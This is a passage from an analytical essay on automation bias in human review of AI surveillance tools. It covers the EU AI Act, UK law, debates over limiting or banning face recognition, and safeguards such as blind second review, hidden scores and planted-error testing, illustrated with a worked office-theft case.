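The rules on live police use have applied since February 2025. Articles 14 and 26 are part of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply to these tools in August 2026. The EU postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 through amendments that came into force in July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. The two-person rule and the limits in Article 26(10) are not binding until the December 2027 date, though other European and national laws still apply.

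### Does being aware of the bias reduce it?

Article 14(4)(b) requires the makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say the AI Act is, to their knowledge, the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias by name. They doubt the provision will do much as written.

The Act gives this duty to the maker, who controls the screen and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, training and whether anyone answers for a mistake, which the police force or security company controls. Article 26(2) requires these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read the two articles together and make these organisations responsible as well.

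They also expect makers to treat the duty as a requirement to notify users. A maker could add an on-screen warning that people tend to trust computers too much, then claim to have complied. Flock already warns officers that its AI makes mistakes.

The face-matching experiments give some reason to doubt that such warnings work. Wrong labels misled the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study even when they had been told that some labels were wrong, and perhaps more so after a run of correct ones. A system that police keep using will usually have produced a run of correct results.

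But these students were all warned in some way, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without a warning. The court cases are weaker evidence, but they also suggest that a warning may not be enough. Kilmer had been warned in Florence's policy that a match wasn't enough, and the Cleveland detective had a disclaimer in his search report.

A successful warning could also do harm by making people reject correct results. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, most of the final mistakes came from people who ignored the software when it was right. Laux and Ruschemeier call this overcorrection and suggest that the Act may tolerate it to keep people in charge. In a police investigation, however, it can mean letting an offender go.

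The criticism of the awareness clause therefore seems right to me, but the clause is only part of Article 14, which also requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. The Act requires oversight to be effective, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this obliges makers to show that their measures work. They want the technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements to refer to current research on the bias.

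Enforcement would be difficult even on that reading. An officer who accepts a single false match may have relied too much on the software, or may have been fooled by the resemblance. An expert would need many decisions, and records of how the reviewers made them, to tell the difference. A log showing that someone confirmed 60 matches in four minutes would be good evidence of a careless check, but taking an hour wouldn't prove that the check was careful.

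### Britain after the consultation

Britain had no statute written specifically for police facial recognition when the Home Office closed its consultation on a new legal framework in February 2026. Until Parliament passes one, police rely on their general powers and national guidance, within the limits of human-rights, equality and data-protection law.

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But the ruling didn't set out what evidence an officer needs after a match.

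The police and the Home Office set the current rules for searches of the Police National Database. These rules require two human checks similar to those in Article 14(5), except that the second checker knows what the first decided. Police chiefs reversed a decision on the threshold within weeks. An Act of Parliament could make such changes harder, or at least require the police to publish them. It would help most if it also defined corroboration, which the existing lead-only rule leaves to the investigator.

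### Guards, number plates and borrowed searches

Most of the American rules here apply only to police use of facial recognition. Detroit's policy, for example, wouldn't prohibit a casino guard from ejecting someone after an alert. It also wouldn't apply to an officer who relied on a misread number plate, a video search for a black fleece, or wrongly linked footage from two cameras, although these leads can be wrong in the same way.

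Older and more general laws cover some of that. Meredith wrote about AI in general, and the constitutional limits in Osorio's case apply to any evidence an American officer uses for an arrest, though not normally to a private guard. The Federal Trade Commission used consumer-protection law against Rite Aid instead, and Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect face data. Consent rules limit whose face a shop can put into its system, but they don't cover how a guard should check an alert.

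European law regulates private security more extensively. Article 14(5) of the AI Act will apply to remote face identification by companies as well as by the state. Data-protection law in the EU and Britain also restricts significant decisions made solely by automated processing, whatever kind of personal data the software uses. Under Britain's version, amended in 2025, the test is whether a person was meaningfully involved. A guard who approves every alert without looking should not count as meaningfully involved, but it is less clear whether one who looks for two seconds and agrees would. Searches for clothing or vehicles mostly fall outside the AI Act's rules on biometric identification.

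Police can also receive the result of a search that their own rules wouldn't have allowed. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran the face search. The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’* reports that a bank investigator told Montgomery County police about the match, and the police didn't mention facial recognition when they sought charges. An independent court official reviews every charge, according to Anne Arundel County's police, who also charged her, but the official can assess only what the police disclose.

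The ACLU wants Maryland to ban police from relying on outside face searches. This would close a loophole, and officers would no longer have to guess which software an outsider had used or how many candidates it returned. But banks investigate real frauds, and some of their matches will be right. A narrower rule would let police follow up a tip from an outside search if they told the judge where it came from and found evidence against the person that didn't depend on the face.

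## How to divide the work so that the human check counts

Requiring a person by law to approve a match doesn't ensure that they will notice a wrong one. People who accept this disagree about the remedy. Police forces mostly want to limit AI to supplying leads, some security companies want it to settle minor matters on its own, and some campaigners want police to stop using it to identify people. Some researchers think human approval mainly protects whoever bought the system.

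### Keeping AI to leads

The notes to a Police1 podcast sponsored by the software company Veritone describe AI as "a force multiplier, not a decision-maker". One guest, a former detective, has spent more than a thousand hours searching through digital evidence, so the appeal of having a machine do the first pass is obvious.

The best argument for this position is that it makes an unreliable tool useful. A candidate list that is mostly wrong can still narrow a search, as long as checking the names takes little effort and doesn't disturb innocent people. An investigator can also use facts the software didn't have, such as an alibi.

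But all of this depends on what the investigator does next, and Porcha Woodruff's arrest showed how little a leads-only rule can require. The rule also treats every output alike. A guard who has to approve every alarm will spend most of the night on alarms set off by branches and delivery vans, and will have less attention left for a burglar.

### Letting software close minor matters

Shikhar Shrestha, the founder of Ambient.ai, would let software handle the branches and vans. He told Security Business that he aims for security operations that are 80% automated and 20% human, and that a small site with his product doesn't really need a person to verify alerts. On its web page *Agentic Physical Security*, the company promises that the human "stays in the loop, but is no longer the bottleneck". Some cybersecurity teams have gone further. PayPal's security chief said that the company had given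 up human-led defence in "some high-confidence use cases" to respond quickly enough, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026).

Ben Green of the University of Michigan, a leading critic of human oversight, partly supports this position. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he sorts decisions by how much individual judgement they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Where a decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, he would leave it mainly to the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

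Nobody knows how serious an alarm is until they know what caused it. A door alarm is trivial if a cleaner propped the door open and serious if a burglar did. When software closes the alarm as minor, it relies on a judgement about the cause that may be wrong. Ambient.ai also hasn't published the error rate that Green's condition would require.

Shrestha says the software explains its alerts in plain language, which helps operators to trust it, but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Buyers also can't tell from an overall accuracy figure how much human work will remain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39% of the output from one system and 30% from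 the other.

### Banning identification

Green rejects both arrangements for face recognition and wants governments to ban police from using it. Amnesty International and other campaign groups have also called for bans, and several American cities and states have passed bans or temporary halts.

One reason is error. Green points out that Detroit's police chief admitted the city's system was wrong 96% of the time, and that police used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. (The 96% is less damning than it sounds, since most names on any long candidate list will be wrong.)

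The other reason would apply even if the algorithm and its reviewers never made a mistake, because the state could still use the system to find out where anyone had been, including at a protest or a clinic. Green argues that better human checks could make this worse, because critics would lose their most persuasive objection.

If the software were banned, police would still identify people, but they would rely more on witnesses and their own eyes, which are unreliable even without misleading software. Police would also lose cases like the Annapolis shooting, where a search named a man already in custody. This seems a good reply to people who want a ban because of errors, but it doesn't address the objection to surveillance. A narrower ban could partly address that objection by forbidding police to scan crowds while letting them search for one face after a serious crime. How much surveillance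 a country should accept in return for solved cases is a political question that a lower error rate won't settle.

### When the operator takes the blame

Green mainly criticizes the promise that a human will catch the mistakes. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the word precisely.

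He argues that the research gives little reason to expect any of these to work. In one study he cites, London police judged three times as many live face matches to be correct as actually were. He also thinks the promise is itself harmful, because it reassures the public about a bad system and shifts blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed. What failed was a horrible investigation".

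*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One example in the paper is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of the cooling water, and they inferred it incorrectly from a tank. Newspapers reported "human error". An operator who approves a clip but can't see what the search left out is in a similar position.

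Blaming operators might be defensible if it made them more careful, but the evidence is mixed. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI dashboard for choosing job applicants. People checked the system's advice more if they had read that it could make errors, but not if they had read that they were responsible for the decision. However, an older flight-simulator study that the paper cites found that responsibility for accuracy reduced automation bias.

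Human checks do sometimes work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who review requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who hasn't answered a lawsuit. The reviewers caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. The task probably suits human checking because a reviewer can look in the file to see whether a document is there, whereas someone comparing two similar faces has no such test.

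Elish's description fits a guard who has 20 seconds and one picture. It fits the investigator in Robert Dillon's case much less well, because he had months, a telephone and number-plate records that pointed away from his suspect.

Green wants to keep people involved, but he wants agencies to show that their proposed human check works before they adopt a system, through experiments with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system. This seems the most useful proposal in the debate because it turns "a human makes the final decision" into a testable claim. It also allows agencies to limit AI to leads in some cases and let it close alarms in others.

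### Sorting decisions by what an error would do

The right arrangement for a decision depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether there is evidence that doesn't come from the software.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Outside evidence | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which clips to watch first | Small, if the rest stay available | Yes, until the footage expires | Not needed yet | Software |
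| Whether to dismiss an office door alarm | Usually small, occasionally a burglary | Partly, while the footage exists | Door log, stock count | Software, while people check a sample |
| Whether to eject a customer | Humiliation, or worse if a guard uses force | Partly | Identity card, receipt | Someone who has talked to the customer |
| Whether to send police to a possible gun | Deaths are possible either way | No | Very little in the time available | A person, at once, with a way to cancel |
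| Whether to arrest someone | Jail, a lost job or home | Only in part | Often plenty, such as phone, bank and work records | A person who has looked for that evidence |
| Whether to report that nobody else was there | A culprit escapes, or a defendant loses a defence | Not after the footage expires | Unfiltered video, door logs, witnesses | A person who has watched more than the search results |

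The gun alert and the arrest could both ruin a life. Police can usually postpone an arrest while they check bank records, but they have to respond to a possible gunman immediately, so they have to rely on cancelling a false alert quickly.

A wrongly dismissed alarm can be corrected only while the recording exists. In Cumbria, footage is normally kept for 30 days, so a mistake found in the sixth week is too late to fix. A team that lets software dismiss alarms should therefore check its sample of dismissed alarms well before the footage expires.

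### Writing a description first

For decisions left to a person, the simplest safeguard is to make the operator describe a clip before opening the software's summary. In a face search, the operator would note the visible features of the probe image, and whether it is good enough to compare, before seeing any candidates. In Fargo, if the footage showed that the thief had no neck tattoo, a note of that would have been awkward to ignore once Angela Lipps's picture appeared.

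Green cites two studies in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision first. Neither involved surveillance video. Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment is a reason for caution. Its participants also answered before they saw the software's result, but they still couldn't tell when it was wrong.

Writing down an answer before seeing the software's won't give a reviewer an ability they lack, but it does leave a record of who changed their mind and when. It should help more with written summaries than with faces, because someone who has just written "a person walks through a door" is likely to notice when the software's summary reads "the suspect flees".

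### Hiding scores, ranks and criminal records

*Linear sequential unmasking* controls the order in which a reviewer receives information. Under the expanded version that Stewart and Kukucka recommend for face searches, the reviewer never sees information irrelevant to the decision. The reviewer sees relevant information that could bias them only later, sees as little of it as possible, and documents it.

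The strictest form would hide all biographies and scores and shuffle the candidates. A milder form reveals the scores after the reviewer records a decision. The reviewer may then change that decision, but the record shows both answers. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that the milder form would expose bias but not necessarily prevent it.

The evidence is strongest for withholding biographies from the reviewer. One paper reports an experiment in which a made-up criminal record roughly doubled a man's share of the identifications. It also cites a study in which DNA analysts read the same sample differently if they knew that a suspect had accepted a plea bargain. But some biographical facts can rule a suspect out, such as his being in prison on the day of the robbery. The reviewer should compare the faces without knowing these facts, and the investigator should use them afterward.

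The evidence for shuffling comes from the fingerprint examiners who favoured whichever print was at the top. Shuffling wouldn't end that habit, but it would stop it from consistently favouring the software's first choice. However, the software's first choice is more likely to be right than its fiftieth, and a tired reviewer who stops halfway through a shuffled list could miss the offender. Shuffling therefore seems sensible for five candidates but could do more harm than good for 200.

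Hiding scores from the reviewer has the weakest support. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, the scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. Still, scores are easy to hide, and a reviewer doesn't need them to compare two faces.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time and reminding reviewers that the offender may not be on the list. Both ideas come from research on eyewitness lineups. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measures reduces wrong identifications in real police face searches.

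### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer

Investigators often ask a colleague to confirm a match, but discussing it together may not help. In another flight-simulator study that Kupfer and colleagues cite, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Since a colleague's verdict can sway people as easily as a computer's, the second reviewer needs to work separately, without knowing what the first decided.

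If an office passes on only confirmed matches, the second reviewer can guess that the first reviewer found a match, even when the first reviewer's name is hidden. To prevent this, the office has to send the whole candidate list and include some lists from which the first reviewer picked nobody.

Blind review would take only a modest amount of staff time. If each review took ten minutes, British police would need about 4,200 hours a month to review all 25,000 searches they run monthly on the Police National Database. That is roughly 28 full-time staff nationwide, fewer than one for each of the 43 forces in England and Wales.

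No experiment appears to have compared blind and ordinary second reviews of police face searches. The case for blind review rests on the earlier calculation, in which two reviewers whose errors were unrelated did much better than two who always agreed.

### Looking for evidence against the lead

A reviewer can work hard and still miss faults by checking the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

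Investigators can check a lead better by first asking what would be true if it were wrong than by replaying the clip, which is the generic check in video work. If Lipps was not the woman in the Fargo bank, she was somewhere else, and her bank records might show where. By asking this, the investigator finds evidence to look for that the software didn't select.

Software might help with this too. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people relied too heavily on a model when they saw its judgement with its evidence and reasoning. Showing them two outputs with contrasting judgements seemed to reduce the problem. A video product could similarly list the differences between two people beside the similarities, though nobody seems to have tested this with footage.

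The wrongful arrests are the best evidence that searching for contrary facts works. The bank records that freed Lipps and the timecard that supported Beau Burgess already existed when police made the arrests. These cases don't show how often such a search would fail, since some innocent people were home alone with their phones off and may have no records to find.

### Marking gaps and spreading corrections

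When software joins sightings from two cameras, it should show the last verified sighting, the first new one and the interval between them, according to Eurasia Review. It should also be able to leave an uncertain link unresolved. The operator in the hospital example would then see "pharmacy door, 8:14; lobby, 8:20; six minutes missing" instead of a line across the floor plan.

Eurasia Review proposes a test for corrections as well. An independent reviewer rejects a plausible but mistaken link, then looks for the original claim in every alert, report and searchable record that copied it. The system passes only if the correction has reached all of them.

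No experiment supports either measure, but the Baltimore County gun alert shows why corrections need testing. A team could run the correction test in an afternoon. The test should include paper notes and messages on guards' phones, because the software can't update them.

### Measuring over-reliance with planted errors

A team can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes. At RSAC, a cybersecurity conference, Randall Degges of the software company Snyk described a common method to IT Brew. A company logs the AI's decisions, asks a person whether they would have made the same ones, and calculates how often the two agree. As the agreement rate approaches 100%, people feel confident about removing the human.

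The percentage of suggestions a reviewer accepts can be badly misleading. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the right ones (855) and 40% of the wrong ones (40) has agreed with the software 89.5% of the time.

| Reviewer | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
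| The reviewer in the example | 855 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 89.5% |
| Rejects one in ten at random, without looking | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |

A reviewer who never looks can get the same agreement score as a perfect one. Agreement could reach 100% only if the reviewer accepted every error the AI made, so a team using Degges's method might remove the human check because its reviewers had stopped checking. The method would be safer if reviewers decided before they saw the AI's answer.

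The remedy is to measure people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI suggestions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the gain was only five points and could have been due to chance.

In daily work nobody knows which suggestions are wrong, so the team has to plant some wrong ones to test whether reviewers catch them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a similar practice at airports, where systems insert pictures of guns, bombs and knives into X-ray images of real bags. Many countries require these systems, which keep screeners alert to threats that rarely appear and identify screeners who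 miss too many.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center slips whole test cases into the routine work of six sections, including the one that handles audio and video. Staff don't know which cases are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, so announced tests may overstate their accuracy.

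A video team could measure how often a reviewer accepts errors by planting wrong candidates in face searches, false links in routes and invented details in summaries. If the reviewer accepts 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. If the reviewer accepts four of ten, the estimate is the same, but the range is about 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be much use. A reviewer who handles 60 suggestions a day, three of them planted, would see 50 planted errors in 17 working days.

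The 40% includes mistakes that the reviewer would have made anyway. To measure the software's effect, the team should show some reviewers the same pictures without its suggestion. If they wrongly match 25% of the pictures, the suggestion accounts for about 15 of the 40 percentage points, and the other 25 come from faces that are hard to tell apart.

Asking reviewers how sure they are before they decide also helps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a measure of reliance that distinguishes between how well people can tell good advice from bad and how willing they are to act on the difference. A reviewer who has doubts but approves a lead anyway may be short of time or afraid of the supervisor. A reviewer who has no doubts about a bad lead needs better pictures or better training.

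If a reviewer accepts a planted error, the system must stop it before anyone acts on it. Planted pictures should show consenting colleagues, or people who couldn't have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding look-alikes who died before the crime, so that picking one is certainly a mistake. The planted pictures also have to look realistic, unlike some of the airport images, which contain visible flaws that could give them away.

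Training with errors may help operators as well as measure their performance. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. But a manager who uses the scores only to discipline operators would create the crumple zone Elish describes. If eight out of ten reviewers accept the same planted face, the fault is probably in the pictures, the screen or the workload.

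### A stolen laptop, from query to finding

A hypothetical theft shows how the procedures fit together. A laptop worth £1,200 disappears from a second-floor meeting room in an office building between 17:30 and 18:45. The room has no camera, but one covers the only corridor leading to it. The security team's software can search video by description, link cameras, write summaries and compare faces with 600 staff badge photographs. We assume the face comparison is lawful.

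The operator writes down the question and the known times, then searches for people with bags in the corridor. The operator saves the query and the nine clips it returns, then watches the unfiltered corridor footage at four times normal speed. In it, the operator sees a cleaner with a trolley, whom the search left out because she had no bag.

Before opening the software's summary of a promising clip, the operator writes: "18:12, person in grey hooded top walks towards the meeting room with a rucksack. 18:15, same clothes and rucksack, walks back. No laptop visible." According to the summary, the suspect took the laptop and left through the car park. The car park claim relies on a link to footage from another camera at 18:19, so the operator records a four-minute gap between the two recordings.

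The face search returns five badge photographs. The operator sees them in random order, without names, jobs or scores, and marks one as a possible match. A colleague in another room gets the same five in a different order and picks the same man. After both have chosen, the screen shows that he is an electrician who once received a warning about missing tools. Neither reviewer knew about the warning, so it can't have influenced them, but both may have picked him because of the same resemblance.

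Next, the operator looks for evidence that the person in the hooded top wasn't the electrician. The access log shows that the electrician's card opened a plant room on the ninth floor at 18:13. Someone could have borrowed the card, so the operator checks the camera outside the room, which shows the electrician's face clearly at 18:14. The two cameras' clocks agree, and the person in the hooded top was still near the meeting room then, so that person isn't the electrician.

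The IT department adds that the laptop joined the wireless network on the third floor at 18:31. It therefore can't have left through the car park at 18:19, and the operator has a new time and place to search. The written finding so far is short:

> A person in a grey hooded top walked towards the meeting room at 18:12 and back at 18:15 with a rucksack. No camera shows the laptop. This person's route after 18:15 is unknown. The laptop was in the building at 18:31.

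The electrician's name stays out of the finding but remains in the search log, with the reason for ruling him out. The software's draft has already gone to the gatehouse, so the operator withdraws it, phones the guards and checks the handover notes for the electrician's name. Otherwise someone might stop him at the gate the next morning.

The times below are rough assumptions, which a team could replace with its own.

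| Step | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Write down the question and known facts | 5 minutes |
| Run and save the search, watch nine clips | 10 minutes |
| Watch the corridor camera unfiltered | 19 minutes |
| Describe the key clip before reading the summary | 6 minutes |
| Mark the gap between cameras | 2 minutes |
| First review of five faces | 10 minutes |
| Second, blind review | 10 minutes |
| Check the access log, other camera and network record | 25 minutes |
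| Write the finding and spread the correction | 15 minutes |
| Total | 102 minutes |

An operator who watched the nine clips, glanced at the top face and approved the draft might finish in 15 minutes and name the wrong man in the report. The full procedure takes 87 minutes longer, which costs £29 at £20 an hour. The description, the gap and the blind review take only 18 of those minutes. Half of the extra time goes on watching unfiltered video and checking the outside records that cleared the electrician.

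A team with ten such thefts a week would need another 14 or 15 hours of staff time, which some teams won't have. For a lunch stolen from the office fridge, the operator could reasonably skip the face search and the records, describe what the camera shows, and name nobody.
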